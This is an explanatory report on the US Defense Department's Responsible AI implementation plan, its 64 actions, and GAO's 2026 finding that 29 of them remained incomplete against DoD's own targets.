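# The 29 unfinished actions in the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Strategy

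## What is the Responsible AI Strategy, and who was supposed to carry it out?

In June 2022 the US Department of Defense (DoD) published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), a plan of 64 numbered actions for putting its ethical principles on artificial intelligence (AI) into practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 29 of the 64 were incomplete as of April 2026.

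The count comes from records of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office leads AI policy in the department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of GAO's report. DoD calls each action a "line of effort" and uses the name "Responsible AI" for its approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five ethical principles. An executive order made "Department of War" a secondary title for the department in September 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025).

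DoD considers a machine to be AI if it performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. Its flagship AI project, Maven, began in 2017. Maven's software identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. According to GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, CDAO officials said the department had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which DoD uses AI, such as automatic target recognition.

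GAO can open a review on its own initiative or when either house of Congress or a committee with jurisdiction asks for one. It began this review because a Senate report accompanying the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025 included a provision for GAO to examine how DoD was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO often recommends remedies for the problems it finds, but it has no authority to compel an agency to adopt them, as the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) explains. The agency's head must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done or plans to do, and any further pressure has to come from Congress. Even so, agencies implement about 75% of GAO's recommendations over four years, according to GAO's web page *Recommendations*.

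DoD drew up the 64 actions and assigned them to its own offices. They are not GAO recommendations, so the finding measures the department against its own plan.

### From five principles to a plan

The principles came first. In the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* of October 2019, the board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended five of them. Its members expected AI to affect every corner of the department and to change the character of war. The Secretary adopted all five on 21 February 2020, and the department announced them in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The Department of Defense (2021) restated them the following year in a memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. In short:

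- Responsible: DoD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for the development, deployment and use of AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it works in operation, with methods, data sources and design documents that an auditor can inspect.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
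- Governable: engineers design the system to do its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow people to disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

The five ethical principles cover all of DoD's AI at any scale, from business software to autonomous systems for combat. A tester can check whether an operator can shut a system down, but it is much harder to test whether people have used "appropriate" judgment and care. None of the five principles has a deadline or an office that has to deliver it.

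The memorandum, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued on 26 May 2021, was the first step toward supplying both. In it the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, ordered that the principles shape DoD's organization and culture as well as its technology, and set six priority areas, or "foundational tenets", for the work. DoD developed them further in the 2022 Pathway, and Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer in CDAO's office, summarized the results that November in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series of online articles from West Point. Taking the two accounts together, the tenets are:

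1. Responsible AI governance. DoD sets up structures and processes for oversight and accountability, both department-wide and inside each component (a component is any major part of DoD, such as a military service, a defense agency or a combatant command). The oversight is to be continuous and to take account of the setting in which people use the technology.
2. Warfighter trust. Operators receive education and training, and DoD builds a framework for testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
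3. AI product and acquisition lifecycle. DoD develops tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from the outset of a project through purchase and use.
4. Requirements validation. Officials write Responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems, including the joint ones that a senior body, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, approves.
5. Responsible AI ecosystem. DoD works with other agencies, universities, companies and allies, and promotes shared norms abroad.
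6. AI workforce. DoD recruits, trains and keeps staff who understand the technology as well as their particular jobs demand.

These are only headings, and the Deputy Secretary wanted something that offices could carry out, so the memorandum called for a Pathway of "executable and practical actions" with timelines and, where applicable, metrics. A first version was due within 90 days and the final one within 150, by 23 October 2021. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Pathway in June 2022, about eight months late. CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) presented it as the route to a "trusted AI ecosystem". The Pathway sorted the 64 actions by tenet and assigned each to a DoD organization or office.

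### Why DoD expected responsibility to speed adoption

DoD argued in the Pathway that ethical rules would speed the military's adoption of new technology rather than slow it. As GAO reads the document, the department expected Responsible AI to do this by building trust and accuracy and overcoming "uncertainty and hesitancy".

The reasoning concerns the people who have to use the systems. For example, an operator who does not know how engineers tested a target-recognition tool, or how often it fails, has good reason to ignore the tool or check all of its output by hand. DoD then gains little from having bought it. Training, testing and monitoring give the operator grounds for relying on the tool in the situations where it works. The memorandum also expressed hope that such work would build the American public's confidence and support partnerships abroad.

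In the Lieber Institute article, Ekelhof addressed the worry that a defense organization that does not move fast may lose to adversaries who do not share its ethical standards. Ekelhof answered that staff should treat the principles as "force multipliers", the military term for anything that makes an existing force more effective. Ekelhof reasoned that trust leads to rapid adoption, which sharpens the competitive edge. The article also argued that the principles did not bring in an outside set of rules, since they rest on commitments DoD already had under the law of war, the Constitution and Title 10 of the US Code, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

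Ekelhof wrote of "appropriate" levels of trust and "justified" confidence because an operator who relies too heavily on a poor system is also a danger. Persuading people to trust AI would therefore not be enough. The Department has to test its systems properly and give users the results, including bad ones.

The argument is plausible as a forecast of how people in a large organization behave, though Ekelhof offered no data for it. It is strongest when reluctant users are the main obstacle to adopting AI. If the delay comes from contracts or access to data, or if leaders can simply order units to adopt a tool, extra testing and training would speed adoption less and might even slow it. If responsibility does speed adoption, then each action that DoD leaves undone slows adoption as well as reducing safety. DoD's leaders have, if anything, grown more insistent on speed since then, most recently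 in a January 2026 AI strategy.

Ekelhof also argued that no single check can make AI use responsible, whether it is an ethical review before purchase, a round of testing or a final review by the commander who decides to use the system. On this view, buyers, engineers, lawyers, testers, policy staff and warfighters all have to consider the principles in their own work for as long as the system is in service. A department that accepts this cannot give the job to one office, which helps to explain why the plan has so many parts.

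### Who was to do what

DoD split the work between a center that writes the guidance and components that carry it out. CDAO officials described the arrangement to GAO as "federated" and collaborative.

CDAO, which refers to both the officer and the office, has the central role. It succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had the coordinating role in 2021 and which DoD dissolved in 2022. The Pathway says CDAO leads everything to do with DoD's adoption of AI, including the ethical principles. Under its charter, CDAO has primary responsibility for policy oversight of how the department develops and deploys AI, and it provides services such as training to the components. It originally reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, whose memorandum had initiated the plan, until DoD placed it under a lower-ranking official in August 2025.

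Within CDAO, the Responsible AI Division supports the work across the department. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to accelerate AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining regulatory barriers. The Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy. It uses "sandboxes", in which several agencies together assess AI use cases against current DoD policy and look for gaps and safety problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools and share them across the department.

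The Pathway makes DoD's components responsible for carrying out specific actions and for identifying the resources, people and expertise to do so. This is sensible in one respect, since the Navy, for example, knows its own systems better than a policy office does. But it also means that a Responsible AI task competes for staff and money with everything else a service or agency has to do. CDAO can issue guidance to a component, but under this arrangement it does not supply the people who would follow it.

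The Pathway called for every component to have a Responsible AI lead, an official who would support the other actions there. CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first actions to be completed. It was probably also one of the easier ones, because a component could meet it by "designating or hiring" someone, and designating can mean adding a duty to an existing employee's job. The existence of the leads is therefore weak evidence about how much time or authority they have.

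The Responsible AI Working Council, which the Deputy Secretary created in the May 2021 memorandum, was meant to link all these people. Its members were to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equivalent rank, senior enough to know their organizations well but well below the officials who set budgets. The participating organizations had 14 days to name them, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center then had 30 days to train them. The council's first job was to write the Pathway. The Deputy Secretary also asked it for a framework for finding and developing Responsible AI experts, due by 1 October 2021, and a report within 120 days on building Responsible AI into how DoD buys AI.

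Fourteen of the sixteen entries on the original membership list were the Joint Staff and central headquarters offices, such as those for policy, acquisition, personnel, testing, privacy and legal affairs. The other two were Special Operations Command and the military departments, which were counted as one entry. The headquarters offices were well suited to drafting a department-wide plan, but fewer of them run AI systems day to day. The list did not include the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency or Cyber Command, each of which later reported an AI use case to GAO, though the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center could approve additional members.

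The memorandum described the council as only "an initial RAI working body", with its future role to be settled in the Pathway. The council became the standing forum where CDAO and the components coordinate Responsible AI. Bot Mutiny, citing GAO's report, says the council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

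## What were the 64 actions?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) sets out 64 actions and names at least one lead office for each. They range from writing clauses for contracts with software companies to holding an international workshop on AI ethics. Each action has a three-part number, such as 1.1.3. The first digit identifies the tenet, the second identifies a group of related actions within that tenet, and the third identifies the action itself.

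| Tenet | Actions | CDAO leads | Others lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 2. Warfighter trust | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Product and acquisition lifecycle | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Requirements validation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Ecosystem | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 6. Workforce | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 64 | 30 | 34 |

The last two columns count each action once, under the first office responsible for carrying it out. Some actions have joint leads, so counting them differently would move a few to the other column.

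Counting the actions also gives each one the same weight. A publicity plan for Responsible AI, with press releases, blog posts and op-eds, is one action (5.2.4), and so is a toolkit for testing AI systems (2.1.2). The 29 unfinished actions are 45% of the list, but they could be a much larger or smaller share of the work.

### What DoD planned under each tenet

Many of the governance actions set up processes to support the rest of the plan. Under 1.1.3, CDAO was to develop metrics for the adoption of Responsible AI, including progress on each of the 64 actions, and report the results to its governing council, which works at the level of four-star officers. The components' Responsible AI leads were to find ways for users and developers to report concerns about how DoD was applying its ethical principles, and to make sure users and developers knew about them (1.1.6). The leads also had to report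 all of their components' AI activities for a department-wide inventory, including each activity's budget line and any industry or academic partners (1.2.4).

Two governance actions deal directly with weapons. CDAO was to explore whether DoD needs a review procedure to ensure that its warfighting capabilities are consistent with the principles (1.4.1). The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy was to add guidance on the principles to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems (1.4.2).

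The actions on warfighter trust were mostly about testing. CDAO was to write a framework showing how testing fits into each stage of an AI system's life (2.1.1). The framework had to include guidance on turning the principles into "testable conjectures", statements that a tester can check. For example, the principle that AI be governable might become the statement that an operator can shut a given system down within two seconds. CDAO was also to build the testing toolkit (2.1.2) and a shared test range where DoD's testers could use the tools easily and continuously (2.1.3).

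The other trust actions concern the systems' operators. Component leads were to require vendors and developers to supply training and manuals before a system reaches the field, so that operators understand its risks and likely performance (2.2.1). They were also to require designers to give trained operators clear procedures for turning a system's functions on and off (2.2.2). Another action was to develop guidance on monitoring systems after fielding, including a process for operators to report changes in performance or unexpected behavior (2.2.3).

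For the product and acquisition lifecycle, CDAO was to assemble two sets of tools. The acquisition toolkit (3.1.1) is for people who buy AI, and its main component is standard contract language. The product toolkit (3.2.1) is for people who build it, and includes templates for project management and for "data cards" and "model cards", which are short documents describing a dataset or a model. In a related action (3.1.3), the office of the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment was to identify ways to protect the government's intellectual property when it buys AI. The aims included avoiding dependence on a single vendor and allowing oversight, since an auditor may be unable to inspect a system if the vendor holds the rights to the data.

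The four requirements validation actions concern the early stage of a system's life, when officials decide what it must do. The Joint Staff was to draft a memorandum for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council listing the changes needed in how DoD sets requirements (4.1.1). CDAO was to build a repository of AI requirements for common uses, so that each program would not have to write its own from scratch (4.2.1). The acquisition office was to produce guidance on writing Responsible AI requirements into future contracts, including contracts for systems outside the department's major acquisition programs (4.2.3).

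The ecosystem actions involve groups outside the Defense Department. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Legislative Affairs was to develop a strategy for dealing with Congress on AI (5.1.4). The research and engineering office and CDAO were to send the White House a ranked list of research gaps, in the hope that civilian agencies would fund work on them (5.2.1). CDAO was to organize a workshop on AI ethics, safety and trust in defense with academics, companies and governments from abroad (5.3.3).

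Under the workforce tenet, the personnel office and several others were to develop a way to identify and track AI expertise across DoD, using standard codes in personnel records (6.1.1). CDAO was to determine whether staff needed more skills to carry out Responsible AI (6.1.2) and to develop standard curricula (6.2.1). The military departments' Responsible AI leads were to create career fields for service members who work mainly on AI, with rules on eligibility for promotion (6.1.3). Without such a field, an officer who spends years on AI may lose promotions to colleagues with more conventional careers.

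### CDAO led fewer than half of them

CDAO has a central role in the plan but leads only 30 of the 64 actions. The other 34, more than half of the plan, depend on other offices, though CDAO has a joint or supporting role in about half of them.

Fifteen of those 34 are assigned to the components, mostly to their Responsible AI leads. These are concentrated in governance and workforce, where the components have to report, train and recruit. The remaining 19 are assigned to other central offices. Research and engineering has five, acquisition has four and policy has three. The rest are spread across offices such as the Joint Staff, public affairs, and privacy and civil liberties.

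CDAO mainly leads the actions where DoD wanted one tool or standard for everyone, and other offices lead where they already own the process that has to change. For example, CDAO could not rewrite the weapons directive by itself because the directive belongs to the policy office. DoD acknowledged in the Pathway that many of the actions were complex and involved several organizations, and it chose lead offices that it believed could coordinate the others.

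Under the same document, component leads were to report progress and obstacles to the Working Council, which could raise them with CDAO's governing council and, when necessary, the Deputy Secretary. An office waiting for another to act would need this route, which depended on the Working Council holding meetings.

The actions also depend on each other. Component leads were to base their metrics (1.1.4) on the ones CDAO developed under 1.1.3. The acquisition office's guidance on contracts (4.2.3) applies the resources from group 3.1, which include CDAO's standard contract language. Components cannot add the new curricula to their training (6.2.2) until CDAO has written them (6.2.1), and recruitment to fill skill gaps (6.1.5) has to follow the analysis that identifies them (6.1.2). A delay in one office can therefore leave another office's action unfinished, even if the second office is not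 at fault.

### What would count as finishing?

By a rough sorting, about half of the 64 actions require an office to produce something once, such as a toolkit, a set of guidelines or a memorandum. Most of the others are recurring duties, questions to explore or staffing tasks, and a few combine several of these types.

"Complete" has a fairly clear meaning for a product. The testing toolkit (2.1.2) had to contain four things:

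- practical guidance for program managers and testers on Responsible AI testing throughout a system's life
- a template for a master test plan, plus templates for individual test plans
- a library of metrics for AI systems, including metrics for trustworthiness and confidence
- tools that detect when an AI system is degrading naturally or is under attack, and that can alert testers or operators during an attack

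DoD also had to make the toolkit widely available to its users. An outsider with access could check whether each item on this list exists. The same is true of the standard contract language in 3.1.1. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's long-awaited 'Responsible AI' pathway highlights flexibility, 'trust'* reported that this language was to include clauses for independent government testing, performance monitoring, training and documentation from vendors, data rights, and an immediate remedy when DoD cannot use a vendor's system in line with the ethical principles.

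DoD can finish a product without changing how it buys or uses AI. A model clause has no effect until a contracting officer puts it into a contract and someone enforces it, so DoD could complete 3.1.1 while its contracts stayed the same. The plan partly addresses this with 4.2.3, the guidance on writing such requirements into contracts, but the guidance also has no effect unless somebody follows it.

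Recurring duties are harder to mark as complete. Under 1.2.1, component leads report to CDAO at least once a year on exemplary AI use cases, best practices, how systems fail and how to reduce the risks. Under 5.1.3, CDAO and others coordinate "regularly" with bodies such as the Office of Management and Budget. CDAO must also run a training program for Responsible AI "champions" every year (6.3.1), and the research and engineering office must "continue" research into emerging AI topics (2.1.6).

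If a component sends its yearly report in 2023 and 2024 and then stops, an official could reasonably record 1.2.1 as complete, because the component set up the process and used it. Another could record it as incomplete, because no report arrived in 2025. A third could argue that officials should mark a yearly duty only as up to date, never as complete. The wording of the action does not settle which is right, and the choice could raise or lower the total.

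Ekelhof's argument in the Lieber Institute article supports the third official. If no single review or test can make the use of AI responsible, much of the work has to continue for as long as the systems are in service. That is a good reason to include recurring duties in the plan, but such duties fit poorly on a list where every item is finished or unfinished.

Several actions combine a one-time task with ongoing work. CDAO was to "create and maintain" a central repository of exemplary use cases (1.2.2) and to "develop and update" the curricula (6.2.1). Maintenance matters because a repository that nobody has updated for two years is of little use to an engineer who wants to know how current systems fail.

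In three actions, an office only has to explore something. CDAO was to explore whether to require yearly training in AI ethics, similar to the department's yearly cyber awareness training (6.2.5). It could complete that action by deciding the training was unnecessary. The research and engineering office was to explore funding for a program to develop Responsible AI tools (5.2.3), which it could do without finding any money.

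The third action, 1.4.1, on reviewing warfighting capabilities, is more demanding. CDAO had to recommend to the Deputy Secretary whether to create a review procedure, identify gaps in existing processes and policies, and estimate how a new review would affect development and fielding times. It also had to consider how the existing legal reviews of weapons could support the ethical principles. CDAO could do all of this and still recommend against a new procedure.

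That would not necessarily be a bad result. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting 'responsible AI'*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, strongly favored updating the existing reviews over adding a separate one for AI. Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reasoned that DoD already had legal reviews and safety standards covering all its systems, which a separate AI review might duplicate. But existing reviews may miss problems peculiar to AI, which is presumably why DoD wanted CDAO to look for gaps. Either way, a mark of "complete" beside 1.4.1 would show that officials had answered the question, but not what their answer was.

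Staffing actions depend on hiring people and keeping them. CDAO was to "fully staff" its Responsible AI office with experts in technology, policy, acquisition, workforce and governance (1.1.1). That can be checked if the office has a fixed number of positions, but an office that is fully staffed one year may not be the next. DoD's internal oversight bodies, including the Inspector General and the offices that lead testing, had to be "appropriately" staffed to oversee the use of AI (1.1.5). An overseer and a budget officer would probably disagree about how many experts that requires.

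CDAO officials counted the appointment of component leads (1.1.2) among the first actions completed. This action has a similar problem, because the leads were also supposed to have "adequate authorities, staffing, and resources".

DoD had some reason to word the actions loosely. It argued in the plan that rigid, uniform requirements would fail because needs vary with the maturity of the technology and the setting where it is used. A tool that sorts maintenance records does not need the same testing as one that identifies targets. But phrases like "as appropriate" let each office decide how much is enough, which makes it harder for anyone else to tell whether the office has finished.

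### Deadlines and estimated timelines

Only one of the 64 actions, 1.2.3, has a deadline written into its description. It required component leads to report any significant barriers to meeting the Responsible AI requirements to CDAO by December 2022, six months after the plan's approval. The reports were to cover missing infrastructure for tracing, auditing and analyzing AI systems, along with the hardware and software that components needed. The leads then had to update the reports every year.

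It made sense to ask for these reports early so that CDAO could learn of problems in time. A component that could not record what its AI systems were doing, for example, would have trouble with any later action on monitoring or traceability. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) highlighted this duty and the yearly report on use cases.

The descriptions of a few other actions include a frequency, such as yearly or "regularly", but no start date. The plan also gave estimated timelines for the work, as FCW, DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense reported.

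The plan's timelines are estimates, so they bind offices less than deadlines would, and a delay in one action can make the estimates wrong for actions that depend on it. CDAO tracks the plan's implementation, including whether the 64 actions across many offices are keeping to their timelines.

### What outside experts expected in 2022

Experts mostly welcomed the plan, largely because it was specific. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that it was much more detailed than DoD's earlier documents and named the offices responsible. Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that it gave a better understanding of which Pentagon offices had the most at stake. Kim Crider, a retired major general who led a national security AI team at Deloitte, called it a significant step toward putting the principles into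 practice.

Some of this praise came from people close to the department. DefenseScoop and C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI roadmap seen helping build warfighter public trust* (2022) together quoted seven outside experts, four of whom had worked for DoD or held senior jobs at consulting firms that could expect business from the plan. Their experience also made them well placed to judge how hard the plan would be to carry out, and several of them had doubts about that.

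Allen thought even the modest-looking parts were "quite ambitious". The department has millions of people and spends hundreds of billions of dollars. Its leaders would need to know, and be able to show, that all of its AI work was responsible, including in life-and-death situations.

The most technical worry was testing. Allen told DefenseScoop that there were generally no mature procedures for proving that a new AI system met the standards for critical missions or for safety. If DoD did not invest in testing early, he said, it could later face a backlog of promising systems that it lacked the capacity to test. Chris Meserole, who led AI research at the Brookings Institution, told C4ISRNET that most of DoD's AI systems learn from data. Methods for testing such systems were sometimes unclear, so scientists did not always know how the systems would fail. Meserole feared that a failure at the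 wrong moment could start a conflict or quickly escalate a crisis.

If Allen and Meserole were right, the testing framework and toolkit (2.1.1 and 2.1.2) were difficult for a reason that better management could not fix. CDAO can write a test plan template in a few months, but a reliable metric for trustworthiness may require research that nobody has done yet. The plan provides for new testing methods in 2.1.6, one of the actions with no natural end.

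Several actions call for shared repositories or workspaces, which need cloud services and data that people across DoD can reach. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told DefenseScoop that these ambitions were in tension with the department's technology infrastructure and security rules, because sharing does not work if data sit in silos and staff have limited access to open applications. The problem applies most directly to the test range (2.1.3) and the repositories of use cases and requirements (1.2.2 and 4.2.1). CDAO leads all three, but completing them would be of little use if the intended users could not log in.

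David Spirk, DoD's former chief data officer, liked the combination of some central testing capability with decentralized execution, but he was concerned about talent. Carrying out the plan would expose weaknesses, and the department would need people with both technical skill and knowledge of the relevant military field to measure and fix them. The workforce actions were meant to supply such people, but many of the other actions needed them from the start.

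DoD also described trust as the goal of the whole plan and used the word dozens of times without clearly defining it, as DefenseScoop observed. Jane Pinelis, then DoD's chief of AI assurance, told the outlet that specialists try to avoid the word because it has some 300 definitions, most of them qualitative. They prefer "justified confidence", which rests on evidence from tests. When Pinelis did measure a warfighter's trust in equipment, she looked at whether the person would use it. Use is easy to observe, but it does not distinguish an operator who has good reason to rely on a system from one who relies on it too much. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* treated standard definitions as a foundational task in carrying out the plan, and the metrics in 1.1.3 would be hard to compare across components without them.

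Some of the experts recommended a working body and a feedback mechanism for the officials in charge of Responsible AI in each organization. Crider reasoned that a difficulty one team met might well be common across the department. Lamberth wanted to see how the Pentagon would tell the military services that the work mattered, and whether the plan would affect how they developed and bought AI.

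## How did GAO arrive at 29, and how far behind its own targets was DoD?

GAO took the number from CDAO's own records. In April 2026, 29 actions were incomplete and 35 were complete. DoD had planned to have about 49 complete by the end of September 2025. It had already reported 35 complete in September 2024, so by its records it made no net progress over the following year and a half.

### What GAO examined

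According to GAO, the Senate provision behind its review (Senate Report 118-188, 2024, pp. 76–77) covered DoD's Responsible AI guidance "among other things". That guidance includes the ethical principles and the 2021 memorandum as well as the Pathway, so GAO had much more to review than the 64 actions. Its 24-page report is organized around questions such as "What is Responsible AI?", and the count of unfinished actions is only one piece of evidence in it. GAO made two recommendations, on the Working Council and staffing, but did not recommend that DoD finish the 29 actions.

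Bot Mutiny reports that the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO used DoD's directives, memoranda and internal documents, questioned CDAO officials, and surveyed ten components about one use case each. The count of 29 comes from the internal documents. The survey was too small to support a department-wide count, and GAO did not present its results as department-wide.

GAO's figure of 378 use cases is from February 2026, and its count of 29 unfinished actions is from April. The count of 29 was about six months old when GAO published it on 14 October, so DoD may have finished some of those actions in between.

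### Whose count is it?

Press accounts differ on who counted the unfinished actions. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on a news blog about federal agencies, says GAO "found" that 29 actions remained incomplete. Bot Mutiny attributes the number to CDAO's documentation, as cited by GAO. By Bot Mutiny's account, then, GAO passed on DoD's assessment of its own work.

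Neither outlet describes GAO checking the entries one by one, which would have been laborious. An auditor would have had to open the testing toolkit (2.1.2) and look for its four required parts, then ask each component for its yearly reports on use cases (1.2.1) and see whether any year was missing. The Senate provision, as GAO describes it, did not call for such checks, so it is safest to treat the 29 as DoD's figure rather than as an independent finding.

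DoD's records could overstate or understate the number of unfinished actions. An office that grades its own work has some reason to mark an action complete too early, which would put the true number above 29. But if a component finishes an action and nobody tells CDAO, the action stays on the list as incomplete. Component leads were supposed to report their progress to the Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so some entries may be out of date.

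DoD's performance report for fiscal 2024, part of the *DoD Strategic Management Plan* (2025), contains a hint that DoD marked actions complete early. DoD reported there that it had completed over half of the actions. As examples, it said it had worked Responsible AI principles into the "DPG", presumably the Defense Planning Guidance, which tells the military services what to plan and budget for. It had also set up a department-wide community of people interested in Responsible AI and begun pilots of a Responsible AI toolkit.

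The testing toolkit in the Pathway had to be widely available, so a pilot, which is limited to a small group of users, would not satisfy that action on its own. But DoD did not specify which action the pilots belonged to, and it may have counted them toward a less demanding one.

### What "incomplete" can mean

DoD counts each action as either complete or not complete, so one that nobody has started counts the same as one that needs only a final signature. The public accounts of GAO's report do not break the 29 down further.

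The fiscal 2024 report gives some idea of the mixture at that time. CDAO acknowledged delays in creating a common repository of use cases. It listed the development of an acquisition toolkit as an objective for fiscal 2025, so that work was still to come or under way. Another action, on a board of advisors for CDAO, was undergoing a "full review" because CDAO's leadership and requirements had changed, which meant officials were reconsidering whether or how to do it.

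DoD may have finished all three since then, and only the late repository is clearly a failure to deliver. If officials decide after a review that a board of advisors is no longer useful, dropping it may be the right decision, but the board would still count as incomplete while the action stayed on the list. GAO still gave the total as 64 in April 2026, which suggests that DoD had not formally removed any actions in almost four years.

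This makes 29 a poor guide to how much work remains. DoD could finish the actions in a few months if most were awaiting approval, but they could take years if most were untouched or depended on research that nobody had done. Adding a column to the public record that marks each action as "not started", "under way", "under review" or "dropped" would resolve most of the uncertainty.

### The targets

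In early 2024, DoD set targets to complete 56% of the plan's actions by the end of fiscal 2024 (30 September 2024), 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026. The targets appear in its fiscal 2025 performance plan, part of the *DoD Strategic Management Plan* (2024).

Since nobody can complete 76% of 64 actions exactly, the table below gives the nearest whole number for each target.

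| Date | Target | Target in actions | Actions complete, by DoD's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | 56% | 36 | 35 |
| 30 September 2025 | 76% | 49 | — |
| April 2026 | — | — | 35 |
| 30 September 2026 | 84% | 54 | — |

The dashes in the last column mark dates for which DoD does not appear to have published a result.

The 35 actions complete in April 2026 are 54.7% of the total. That is 14 actions short of the target for September 2025, a deadline that had passed about seven months earlier. It is also 19 short of the target for September 2026. Bureaucracy Times puts the gaps at roughly 21 and 29 percentage points. (The 29 points have nothing to do with the 29 actions.)

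The comparison with the 2026 target is less fair, because DoD still had about five months left. At an even pace between the targets of 49 actions in September 2025 and 54 in September 2026, DoD would have completed about 52 by the end of April, 17 more than it had. To meet the 2026 target, it would have had to finish 19 actions in five months, after taking 27 months to finish the first 35. It could have done that only if many of the 19 were nearly done.

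Even if DoD had met all three targets, ten actions would have remained incomplete in October 2026, more than four years after Deputy Secretary Hicks signed the Pathway. So DoD's schedule allowed for about ten of the 29 unfinished actions, and the other 19 are the shortfall against it. That schedule was arguably generous, since DoD wrote these later targets when it already knew how the first year and a half had gone. The Pathway's own estimated timelines provide a separate measure.

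### No net gain after September 2024

For fiscal 2024, the Department of Defense (DoD) reported completing 54.69% of the actions, against a target of 56%. That works out to 35 of 64 actions. DoD was therefore one action short, since 36 would have been 56.25%.

DoD's first target had no published baseline. The same report gives the fiscal 2023 result as "N/A", and DoD's performance report for that year used this measure's current number, 5.2.3.1, for a measure about an invoicing system. DoD also set the target about five months into the fiscal year it applied to, when officials could probably see roughly where they would end up. Coming within one action of it is not strong evidence that they could forecast the later years as accurately.

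CDAO described the 2024 target as "essentially met", which is reasonable for a gap of one action. But CDAO also considered the target achieved because the Responsible AI Division and its partners had completed all the actions they led. This reasoning is weaker because the measure covers all 64 actions, and more than half of them belong to offices outside CDAO. If a target counts as achieved once one division and its partners have done their share, it no longer shows whether the whole department is keeping up.

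CDAO's explanation also implied a problem for fiscal 2025. If the division had finished its own share, other parts of CDAO or other offices would have to complete the 14 further actions needed to reach 49. CDAO could encourage the other offices, but it did not control their staff or budgets.

By April 2026 the count was still 35. DoD's records show that it completed 35 actions in a little over two years, reaching that total in September 2024, and then added nothing for about 18 months. Bureaucracy Times asked why progress was below 55% several months after the 2025 deadline, which is harder for DoD to explain when progress had stalled completely than if it had only been slow. GAO's audit also began in September 2024, so almost the whole standstill took place during the audit.

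The number of complete actions could be 35 in both 2024 and 2026 for several reasons. DoD may have finished nothing more. It may have finished several actions while officials reopened as many others, so the two sets of 35 would differ. Officials might reopen an action because a component stopped sending its yearly reports, for example, or because a newly staffed office lost people. Or components may have finished actions that CDAO never recorded.

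Of these explanations, a standstill seems the most likely, though the evidence is thin. The Responsible AI Division could not finish most of the remaining actions by itself, and the Working Council stopped meeting at about the time the count stopped rising. Reopened actions would explain the unchanged total only if they exactly matched newly finished ones, which would be a coincidence. Poor record-keeping is harder to rule out. It would mean that more work may have been done than the count shows, but also that CDAO had lost track of a plan it was supposed to be tracking.

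It is also unclear whether DoD still uses the measure. The management plan that contained it ran through fiscal 2026. Its successor, the Department of War's strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2030, has five goals and 18 objectives for business operations. The goals cover the workforce, financial management, business operations, real property and a "digital-first" transformation, and responsible AI is not one of them. DoD may still have kept the measure, because it published the old targets in a yearly performance plan and could do so again. If it has dropped the measure, GAO's figure for April 2026 may be the last public count for some time.

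### Counting tasks and measuring practice

Even if DoD had met its target and completed 54 actions, Congress would not know from that number how many of DoD's AI systems had been properly tested, or how many operators had been trained before they used one.

DoD foresaw this problem in 2022. Action 1.1.3 required CDAO to develop metrics for the adoption of Responsible AI, and progress on the 64 actions was to be only one part of those metrics. Bureaucracy Times reports that, according to GAO, CDAO had tracked the completion of individual actions but had not developed metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI. If so, CDAO did only the easiest part of action 1.1.3.

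This finding is less certain than the count of 29, because only Bureaucracy Times reports it, and the blog does not mention 1.1.3 by number. But the targets it reports match DoD's plan, and its count of 29 matches Bot Mutiny's. DoD's published targets are also consistent with the finding. Under the performance goal, CDAO was to supervise how DoD built, bought, tested and adopted tools for Responsible AI, and to hold personnel accountable for their part in the Pathway. DoD's only measure for this goal was the percentage of actions completed.

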